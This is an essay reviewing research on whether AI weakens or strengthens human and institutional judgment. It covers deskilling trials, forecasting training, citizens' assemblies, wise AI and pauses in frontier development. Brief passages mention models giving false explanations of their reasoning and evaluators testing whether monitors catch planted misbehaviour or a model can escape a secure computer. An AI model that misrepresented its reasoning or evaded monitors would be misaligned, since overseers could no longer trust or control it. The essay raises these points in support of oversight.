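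None of these tools could write an argument or recommend a decision. Margondai and colleagues think this is a reason language models might affect people differently, and they rightly call it a hypothesis.

### Learning with AI at hand

Trials with language models have begun to test whether using them weakens people's own skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had American adults solve fraction problems. They randomly gave about half the participants GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others.

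The result varied with how people used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered performance.

The people with AI had probably practised less and, as Liu and colleagues suggest, come to expect immediate answers. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so some may not have bothered once the work became harder.

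Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews other trials, many of them longer. Their results go in both directions:

| Who took part | How AI helped | Result without AI, compared with people who did not have that help |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 secondary school pupils learning mathematics | Ordinary chatbot | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Pupils in the same trial | Chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
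| 52 software developers learning a new code library | Coding help on request | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| 120 undergraduates | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days |
| 211 people who sat a supervised test | Assistant for explanations or text | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain lasting a week |
| 968 people practising empathic communication | AI commented on their own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

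*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the developers in that trial did not finish significantly faster. In most of these trials, people learned less when AI did the thinking, and at least as much when they did it themselves and AI explained or criticised. Fan calls this a strong candidate for an explanation, but not an established one, because no trial randomly assigned how much thinking people did. Fan also warns that the trials are too small and specific to show whether AI is making whole populations less able.

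Few trials test judgment itself. One that comes close is reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people assessed the truth of news items over four weeks. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points while they were talking to the AI. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items immediately after a session had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so they showed no measurable learning over the month. Each session seems to have left them less watchful for a while, rather like the Polish doctors.

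*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of such work, mentions another experiment in which AI helped people while they used it but left them neither better nor worse afterwards. People may also find it hard to tell whether they are learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's results with AI overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though the people who asked may have been weaker solvers to begin with.

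Professional Go players, by contrast, can study with AI but have to play without it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. When this dependence is high, a single move can affect several fights at once. It began to rise after 2008, jumped between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo, and then settled at a higher level than before. Players at the top of their profession have changed how they think by studying a machine that outplays them. A more complicated game isn't necessarily a better one, though, and players still make more errors as the fights accumulate.

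### How better advice could leave everyone worse off

AI could also damage judgment even if it improved every individual decision at the time. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses investing as an example. An investor has to know how shares and bonds work, and also how much risk they can bear and when they will need the money.

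People gain general knowledge while solving their own problems. Someone who works out how to invest their savings also learns about bonds, and some of what they learn reaches other people. They aren't rewarded for this contribution, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. When an AI gives them good advice about their own case, they put in less effort, and the community learns less.

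Suppose a decision succeeds only if people have both the general knowledge and the facts of the particular case right. They get the general part right 80% of the time and the particular part 60% of the time, so 48% of decisions succeed. AI raises accuracy on the particular part to 90%, and success rises to 72%. But people now study less, and over the years their accuracy on the general part falls to 40%. Only 36% of decisions then succeed, although the AI's advice about particular cases is as accurate as ever. People end up worse off than before AI if their accuracy on the general part falls below about 53%.

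Knowledge declines in the model because the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is 1 divided by the remaining uncertainty. If people's learning adds *L* in each period and change in the world adds uncertainty *s*, then

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *L*) + *s*.

With *X* = 5, *L* = 5 and *s* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2, so *X* stays at 5. If AI leads people to learn half as much (*L* = 2.5), *X* gradually falls to about 3.9. It would stay there if people kept learning at that rate, but in the model, knowing about one's own case is worth less to someone who understands less of the general subject. People therefore learn even less, and *X* falls further.

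If the AI is accurate enough, this can continue until no general knowledge is left, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. But in their model, complete collapse requires effort to change by roughly 4% or more for every 1% change in what learning is worth, so a 10% fall in its value would cut effort by about a third or more. It is unclear whether real people respond that much, since many learn because they are curious or because a school makes them. The model also has a milder result, that welfare can start to fall once AI becomes more accurate than some optimal level. This is more worrying because it doesn't require everyone to stop learning.

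Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. In real communities, older people pass on what they know, which could stop the decline. The basic model also assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. That was a fair simplification for an adviser on personal investments, but it doesn't describe mathematics in late 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI generates knowledge itself, some general knowledge survives even if people stop learning. However, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the AI itself relies on what people have learned, its advice will get worse as they learn less.

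There are some signs of the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that people ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, because they now ask AI. They also cite a similar decline on Wikipedia in subjects that ChatGPT covers well. The loss matters less if people had already answered the missing questions many times.

The Stone Center concludes from the model that governments should take the drastic steps of temporarily banning AI agents until public knowledge recovers and then permanently capping their accuracy. A cap would mean deliberately giving patients worse medical advice, so it would call for evidence that the model's mechanism is strong. The model also supports the much milder remedy of helping people share what they learn, which in the model raises welfare however good the AI is.

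### The work that beginners used to do

People at work have mostly acquired judgment incidentally, while doing their jobs. Turekian and colleagues describe how beginners tested their assumptions against reality, got corrections from experienced coworkers, and saw how decisions turned out. Employers didn't have to plan this learning, but they will have to if AI does the work instead.

The harm from automating junior work depends on how much beginners learned from it. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it is trustworthy only if the situation has regular patterns and the person has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Much junior work does not meet these conditions. A trainee lawyer who reads 10,000 documents and never hears which of them mattered at trial becomes a faster reader, but probably not a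 much better judge of evidence. Drafting advice does teach judgment if a partner corrects the draft and the trainee later hears what the client did with it. Employers could automate work that gives no such feedback without much harm to trainees' development.

The damage would also take a long time to appear. If it takes ten years to become a good reviewer, a profession that stopped taking beginners in 2026 would not run short of reviewers until about 2036, and its costs would fall in the meantime. The shortage would matter only if AI still needed human reviewers by then, and employers are in effect betting that it won't. If they're wrong, they can't fix the shortage quickly, because new reviewers would also need ten years to become good.

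AI might also shorten those ten years. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) reports that Catalini, who warns that companies are cutting off their own supply of experts, also thinks beginners could practise with AI and might gain years of experience in months. This is a prediction, but the trial of empathic communication shows how it might work. A trainee could decide 50 past cases in a week, learn what happened in each and have an AI criticise the reasoning, whereas ordinary work might offer five such cases in a year. Pilots already learn to handle engine failures by practising on simulated ones. A serious limit of practice cases is that they can't teach a trainee to notice what nobody has written down, because somebody has already chosen which facts to include.

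### Training in wise reasoning

The experiments on Solomon's paradox suggested that people reason more wisely about their own problems when they describe them from outside. Igor Grossmann and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Training for Wisdom* (2021). In two experiments, one lasting a month and the other a week, a total of 555 Canadian and American adults kept a diary about the most significant event of each day. Some wrote in the first person ("I was angry") and others in the third ("she was angry"). In both experiments, people who wrote in the third person got better at reasoning about conflicts in their own lives. They recognised more of what they didn't know and considered more points of view.

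The benefit carried over from the events in the diary to other conflicts, which is encouraging for a practice that takes a few minutes a day. But the researchers measured it soon after the diaries ended, so it may not last. They also measured how people reasoned about a conflict, and someone can reason well about a quarrel on paper but still act on their anger.

Ellen Lee and colleagues pooled a much larger body of trials in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2020. They found 57 randomised trials, with 7,096 participants, of programmes to improve one of three components of wisdom:

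| Component | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as empathy and compassion | 0.43 |
| Emotional regulation | 0.67 |
| Spirituality | 1.00 |

These are respectable effects. An improvement of 0.43 means that about two-thirds of participants ended up above the average of those who didn't take part. But fewer than half of the trials found a significant improvement, the results varied widely, and there were signs that disappointing trials of prosocial behaviour had gone unpublished. More importantly, none of the three is judgment. A programme may make someone calmer and kinder without making them better at telling which of two treatments will work. It would help mainly when a person knows what to do but is too upset or selfish to do it.

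Robert Sternberg and colleagues designed a course to teach wisdom to American pupils aged about 12 to 14, who used history to practise applying Sternberg's balance theory. For example, pupils might ask how events their textbook called settlement had looked to the people who already lived there. The published work describes the principles and lessons in detail, but there is little controlled evidence that the pupils went on to make better decisions. Brian Bruya and Monika Ardelt tested something similar in 2018 with about 300 university students. Self-rated wisdom improved over a semester in the courses that taught for it most intensively. However, students were not randomly assigned to courses, and a course in wisdom may teach people which answers a wise person would give on the questionnaire without making them wiser.

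### Training in forecasting and against bias

The best evidence comes from forecasting, because researchers can score forecasts against what happened. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project competed in forecasting tournaments funded by American intelligence services. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them to start from how often similar things had happened, average several estimates, update on new evidence and review their mistakes.

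Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Forecasters made predictions for many months after the training, on subjects from elections to wars, so the benefit lasted and carried over to new problems. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary people can improve their factual judgment, but it comes from volunteers who liked forecasting enough to do it in their spare time and who didn't have to act on their predictions.

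Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether training reduces bias by having people play a computer game or watch a video about common biases, such as the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game cut bias by about 32% immediately and about 24% two months later, and the video by about 19% both times. These figures come from tests of bias, on which people might do well by recognising the type of question.

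Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge therefore hid the test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They studied 290 graduate students whose course included a business case about whether to enter a car race despite a history of engine failures. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the right answer is to withdraw. Some students played the game before they worked on the case and others afterwards, and nobody told them that the two were connected. Those who had already played were less likely to choose to race. Almost no other study in this field has tested a decision, but this one was a classroom exercise with nothing at stake, and the timetable rather than a random draw determined who trained first.

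### How human gains compare with AI's

We can put the gain from forecasting training roughly on the same scale as AI's progress. A forecaster who is 70% confident in each answer and right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21. A 10% improvement lowers that score to 0.189, which is equivalent to raising both confidence and accuracy to about 75%. This equals a gain of about 4.5 points on the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses.

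Between the second quarter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, the Metaculus bot team narrowed its gap with the professionals from 20 points to 0.26. At that pace, AI gained as much in about three months as a person gains from the training. The comparison is rough, since the questions changed from season to season and the bots did especially badly in 2025. But the difference would remain even if the estimate were off by a factor of two, and a person can't get another 10% by taking the same course again.

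So if "fast enough" means keeping up with AI at forecasting, individuals can't do it. They might still learn the different skill of using a better forecaster well. In the earlier example, a reviewer overturned 5% of an AI's right answers. To use an AI that is right 95% of the time well, that reviewer would have to bring the figure below about 3.2%, a cut of more than a third. That is slightly more than the immediate effect of the debiasing game, which may not work on this kind of mistake at all. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer would have to cut the figure by almost nine-tenths, and no known training has an effect that large.

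### Practice that the evidence supports

People who want to learn from AI should try the problem first and then ask for hints or criticism. The trials in mathematics and communication support this, though not conclusively. But trying first can lead to worse work. Clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues reached better diagnoses when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. A hospital could resolve this conflict by having clinicians use AI in whatever order works best for current patients, and give their own diagnosis first when they practise on past cases.

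Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, either with patients or in simulations, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. The proposal is sensible but hasn't yet been tested in a trial. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it, so practising on patients without AI would leave about eight more in every 100 with an undetected adenoma. Simulations and recordings avoid that risk. The pilots' results also suggest practising the skills that fade without use. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but leaves the map display on is practising flying by hand, which lasts anyway, and would do better to practise working out where the aircraft is without the map.

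Anyone can record their own predictions, with a probability and a date for each, and score them later. The tournament results support both this practice and the habit of going back over mistakes. The main difficulty is needing many predictions to learn much. Someone who is perfectly calibrated and says "80%" 25 times should expect to be right 20 times, but could easily be right 16 or 24 times by luck. With 400 predictions, the share they got right would usually fall between 76% and 84%. A hospital doctor who predicts each patient's length of stay could collect 400 results in a year, but a minister who decides on the retirement age won't collect 25 in a lifetime.

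## Whether institutions can be made wiser

Individuals can't improve their judgment as fast as AI is improving at forecasting. But governments, companies and courts make many of the most important decisions, and an institution can be wiser than the people in it. For example, an appeal court can correct a bad ruling even if the judge who made it doesn't learn from the mistake. A wise institution notices its errors, hears dissent, considers long-term interests and those of people outside it, and reverses course when it is wrong.

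*Loops for Wisdom* (Mulgan, 2021) draws on psychology, organisational design and computer science. It asks how a society could become wiser, whereas psychologists more often start with individuals.

### Wise people in a badly designed group

Igor Grossmann, who ran the diary experiments on wise reasoning, noticed this habit while interviewing behavioural scientists for a podcast. He asked what structural change would help communities make wiser decisions, and most of his guests gave advice for individuals, such as managing their emotions. In *A wiser society, one person at a time?* (2026), he calls the hope that wiser individuals will add up to a wiser society "trickle-up wisdom". He thinks it rests on the fallacy of composition, which assumes that whatever is good for each member is good for the group. For example, a household that saves more is safer, but if every household saves more at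 once, demand falls and many people lose their incomes.

Grossmann made the mistake in his own laboratory, where he at first concentrated on each student's individual performance. The students competed, distrusted one another and hid their errors, although the laboratory studied intellectual humility. It took him years to repair the damage, partly by giving credit for help and criticism as well as for individual results. This is only an anecdote, but the students' knowledge of humility did not protect them from bad incentives.

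Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes say in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* that how wisely people reason varies greatly with their culture, region, economic class and situation. If so, changing people's surroundings may improve their reasoning more than training does. It would be a fallacy of composition to assume that wiser individuals must make a wiser group, but a jury of better reasoners would probably still reach better verdicts.

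### Small nudges and large samples

Grossmann also argues that interventions aimed at individuals have small effects. His main evidence concerns nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials in academic journals with most of the trials that two American "nudge units" had run for federal and local government:

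| | Journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Much of the gap comes from what researchers publish. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, and researchers rarely write up trials that don't. Published trials that just reached significance outnumber those that just missed it by more than four to one. In the final version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

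These results do not show that structural reform works better, because no trial in the comparison tested structural reform. DellaVigna and Linos also left out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects, and they consider 1.4 points a likely lower bound for what behavioural science can achieve. Another letter costs almost nothing, and an extra 1.4% of 23 million people is about 320,000. No one designed these letters to make people wiser, either. Grossmann has a stronger point about side effects. He cites an experiment in which people who learned of a nudge towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax, so a cheap policy can reduce support for a better one.

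The comparison is more informative about two ways of organising research. The nudge units recorded every trial, including the failures, while the journals mostly printed successes. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the units' average effect, the median answer was 4 points, but people who worked on nudges, whose institutions had let them see their failures, said 1.95.

### Spain's transplant coordinators

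Grossmann's other example is a structural reform. Spanish law has presumed since 1979 that people consent to donate their organs, and many people credit that default for Spain's rate of donation after death, the highest in the world. *Presumed consent* (Fabre, Murphy and Matesanz, 2010) credits hospital organisation instead. Ten years after the law, Spain had only about 14 donors per million people, the same as Britain. In 1989 Spain began placing a transplant coordinator in every hospital that retrieves organs, as part of a new national system. Over the next 20 years its rate rose to 34 or 35, while Britain's hardly changed.

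Most coordinators are intensive care doctors who do the job part-time. They check for possible donors every day and speak to the families, whose decision is final even though the law presumes consent. *Ten Lessons From the Spanish Model of Organ Donation and Transplantation* (Streit, Johnston-Webber et al., 2023) reports that outside auditors also examine the hospitals, and that the national agency compares hospitals' results to find where they could improve. These reviews can reveal donors whom doctors missed without realizing it.

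Spain did not test the reform in a controlled trial, and coordinators may not deserve all the credit. Fabre and colleagues report that Spain had 87.5 intensive care beds per million people and Britain about 27, so Spanish doctors could admit more of the dying patients who might become donors. Matesanz, a co-author, directed the Spanish agency when the paper appeared, so he had a stake in crediting its work. The law may also matter more than they think, since *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* found higher rates of donation after death in countries that presume consent, even excluding Spain. Still, the law alone does not easily explain the timing, and *Improvidence, Precaution, and the Logical-Empirical Disconnect in UK Health Policy* describes the law as at most one of several contributors.

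### Evidence that institutions ignore

In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell urged governments to treat reforms as experiments. Some now do, but they don't necessarily act on the results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed 30 American cities that had together run 73 trials with a nudge unit. The cities adopted the nudge they had tested after only 27% of the trials.

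Whether a nudge worked in a trial made little difference to whether cities adopted it. Collins notes in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30% of the nudges with significant benefits and 25% of those that seemed to do harm. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a letter the city already sent or introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so they attribute it to inertia rather than money. A change to an existing letter stays in place unless someone removes it, but someone has to remember to send a new letter again.

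Dissent may also need to be part of the routine. In Cassidy and Grossmann's *Special Series Episode 5*, the wisdom researcher Justin Brienza discusses red-teaming, in which some staff are assigned to attack a plan, and premortems, in which everyone imagines that the plan has failed and explains why. Both let people say what they might otherwise keep to themselves. By the same logic as the letters, an organisation will probably get more from these exercises if it requires one before any plan goes ahead.

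### Pooled forecasts and prediction markets

Institutions can improve their factual judgment by combining many people's forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a set amount if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of 70%. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and software combines them.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters to predict 261 world events through either markets or polls. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets when software gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and corrected for excessive caution. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that forecasts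 from markets inside Google, Ford and a third firm had up to 25% lower squared error than experts' forecasts.

Accuracy wasn't enough to get decision-makers to use the forecasts. American intelligence agencies funded the tournament behind Atanasov's study and ran their own internal market for about a decade, but never made such forecasts a regular part of their reports. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). The interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, leaders' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the forecasting platforms could do. Better AI forecasts would face the same obstacles.

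### Citizens' assemblies

An institution can't get its goals from forecasts. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear from experts and each other before they make recommendations. In 2019, for example, James Fishkin and colleagues had about 500 American voters discuss national policy for a long weekend. On the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together than those in a control group did. No government had promised to act on their views, and none did so directly.

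Governments have responded very differently to other assemblies. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing it for any reason. Parliament took up the question, and in a May 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In France, 150 citizens worked on climate policy for nine months and made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". The members later gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

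Citizens' assemblies bring in outside interests, and the Irish assembly helped politicians act on a question they had avoided for decades. Showing that assemblies make better decisions is much harder, because people disagree about what "better" means. Ireland's result shows only that 99 citizens who had studied the issue reached a conclusion similar to the voters'.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

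Assemblies are expensive and slow, and AI might make them cheaper. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system for this with 5,734 participants in total. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower its voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the draft predicted to be most widely acceptable, the members criticise it, and the language model revises it.

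Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, as if four people in 100 had changed sides on an evenly split question. The revised statements included minority objections, and the results held up in a virtual assembly of people chosen to represent the British population. However, the system doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false, and no decision-maker was waiting to use the results.

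Public bodies have since tried related tools. In 2024 Taiwan's government had about 450 randomly selected citizens discuss fraudulent online advertisements in small video groups with an automated moderator, and the legislature passed a law on them a few months later. Early in 2025 nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted and voted on ideas for the area's 25-year plan, and AI summarised the results. Neither place ran a comparison without AI, and the Kentucky participants were self-selected. People may also be reluctant to take part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse.

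### A wisdom explosion

AI could supply wisdom as well as help people pool their own. Many researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong proposes aiming for the same process with wisdom. It could take place in a single AI or in a group of organisations whose staff and AI advisers make each other wiser. Gains in wisdom might lead to further gains because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which of their assumptions to question.

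Leong thinks this would be safer than an intelligence explosion, for several reasons:

- It may need less powerful models, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest, so it would add less to dangerous capabilities.
- Reckless people value wisdom less, so fewer of them would pursue it.
- Those who did would progress more slowly, because people have to be fairly wise already to choose good advice.
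- Anyone reckless who succeeded might see their own foolishness and stop.

The third reason exposes a weakness in the plan. Suppose an organisation repeatedly chooses between two changes to how it works, one that would make it a point wiser and one that would make it a point more foolish. It gains an average of 0.2 points per round if it chooses correctly 60% of the time, but at 40% it loses 0.2 points and its next choices get worse. The feedback could therefore make a foolish organisation more foolish, and an organisation may not know whether it is foolish.

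Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, describes four ways to build the advisers:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train a separate model on each of several people whom the developers consider wise, and have the models confer | Good data is scarce, and somebody has to choose the people |
| Direct | Train a model on people's examples and ratings of wise advice | Wisdom is hard to rate, and raters may reward flattery |
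| Principled | Work out what wisdom is and build a model on those principles | The research could take more than a lifetime |
| Scattergun | Have a model choose suitable sayings from a fixed collection | The sayings are disconnected and hard to apply |

Leong favours imitation because developers can check whether a model matches a particular person by asking that person, which is far easier than checking whether its advice is wise. Users would also see the advisers disagree, so they might trust them less blindly. But a faithful copy is only as wise as the original, and Leong's hope that copies could become wiser by conferring is untested. Leong describes these assessments as quick impressions.

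### Whether wise AI would be safe

Johnson and colleagues also expect wise AI to be safer. Developers who try to give an AI the right values have to decide whose values those are, and may make today's mistakes permanent. They could instead teach it to reason wisely about conflicting values. For example, it might by default avoid any action that is harmful according to any of several competing moral views, while checking that it had understood those views. An AI that knew the limits of its abilities could also anticipate its failures. Johnson and colleagues add that institutions such as governments and markets already manage conflicts between people's values, and could do the same for AI.

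Johnson and colleagues' evidence that wisdom brings good aims comes from people. Wise reasoners tend to care more about the common good, but that link may not hold for a machine. If wisdom means only a set of reasoning strategies, it can serve bad aims, since a swindler also has to understand other people's perspectives and a patient tyrant weighs the long term. If it includes concern for others, developers who want a wise AI must first give it good values, which is the problem wisdom was supposed to help them avoid. Johnson and colleagues also ask whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends.

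It is also unclear who could recognise advice wiser than their own judgement, since there is nothing like a proof checker for long-term plans. Scalable oversight might help check the factual steps, but not the choice of aims. Johnson and colleagues recommend introducing wise AI slowly because only experience can fully test it, but testing would then lag behind the technology's development. Smith (2026), in *Wisdom Takes Time. We're Running Out of It*, warns that self-improving AI is using up the time needed for the old ways of recognising wisdom.

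Even good advice could weaken the judgment it was meant to support, since people who let AI think for them tend to learn less. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* raises a different objection to relying on AI advice. It describes wisdom as mostly intuition, where an experienced person sees at once what to do but can't fully explain why. AlphaGo used a network that suggested promising moves immediately, much like intuition, along with a methodical search through what might follow. People can't check an intuition step by step, as they can a search, so they have to take it on trust. The essay therefore recommends building AI that reasons carefully and openly, and leaving moral judgments to people until there is more reason to trust AI.

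This is sensible advice for institutions, which have to give reasons to the people they govern. But it depends on an unusual definition of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom largely as managing one's own reasoning, and expect it to make an AI's decisions easier to explain. Asking a model for open reasoning may not produce it, because they also cite research suggesting that models produce false explanations of how they reached their answers. A careful written argument can still be useful, because people can test its steps even if the model reached its conclusion another way.

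### Choices that nobody can check afterwards

A government might put off irreversible decisions in unfamiliar territory until AI is wiser. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people must still do some of the preparation themselves, even if AI does what its developers intend. He is concerned with questions that evidence can't settle and whose answers help determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake. These include what makes a belief rational, how to act when some possibilities haven't occurred to anyone, and what to do when one is unsure which standards to use.

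Suppose a government can either save 5,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion. The gamble saves 10,000 lives on average but will almost certainly save nobody. An AI with a perfect forecasting record could confirm the odds and still have no evidence about whether to gamble. Defending its principles on the grounds that they had worked before would already assume a standard for what counts as working.

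An AI could think about such questions for longer than any person, but its conclusions would depend on the attitudes it started with, and it would pass those attitudes on to the systems it helped to build. It might behave well on tasks that people can check without sharing their attitudes on questions whose answers they can't check. DiGiovanni therefore wants people to do some of this thinking in advance, at least in outline, though he leaves open how much. An institution could act on his argument by listing the decisions it will not delegate until people have debated the standards behind them.

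### What a waiting period could buy

Spain's organ donation rate rose by about one donor per million people a year for 20 years. Metaculus's forecasting bots went from clearly behind professional forecasters to level with them in little more than a year. Leong lists this mismatch in speed among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because governments don't have procedures for a technology that changes so fast.

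One response is to slow the technology at set points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He also proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. A fixed wait would take up a larger share of each development cycle as AI research got faster. If building a model takes 180 days, a 90-day wait is a third of the cycle. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the wait is three-quarters of the cycle, and a company could produce at most about three such models a year.

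Institutions can learn something important in 90 days if they have prepared. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient on March 19, 2020. On June 16 the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and the health service approved it the same day. The hospitals already had a research network, the trial had a clear measure, deaths within 28 days, and doctors were ready to act on the result. An AI evaluator could test within 90 days whether monitors catch planted misbehaviour, or whether a model can break out of a secure computer.

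The same period is too short for the slower parts of judgment. METR's narrow review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared in October, so a review of that kind could take most of the wait. Ireland's assembly spent about five months on abortion, and the referendum came a year later. A standing assembly could respond faster, but its members would have to study AI before the wait began. A wait of this length would not reveal a model's effects on jobs or politics.

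Waiting periods also work for different reasons in different settings. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) estimated that making Americans wait a few days for a gun reduces gun homicides by about 17%, presumably because some buyers calm down. An AI company's reasons to hurry will be just as strong after 90 days, so waiting alone won't have a comparable effect.

Merger law is a better model for an AI waiting period. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials see a problem, they can demand more documents, which extends the wait until after the companies supply them. A similar wait for AI would allow useful deliberation, but reviewers would need the evidence on the first day, questions they had agreed on beforehand, and the power to extend the wait if answers were missing. If the wait ended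 after 90 days regardless, a company could spend it preparing the next training run.
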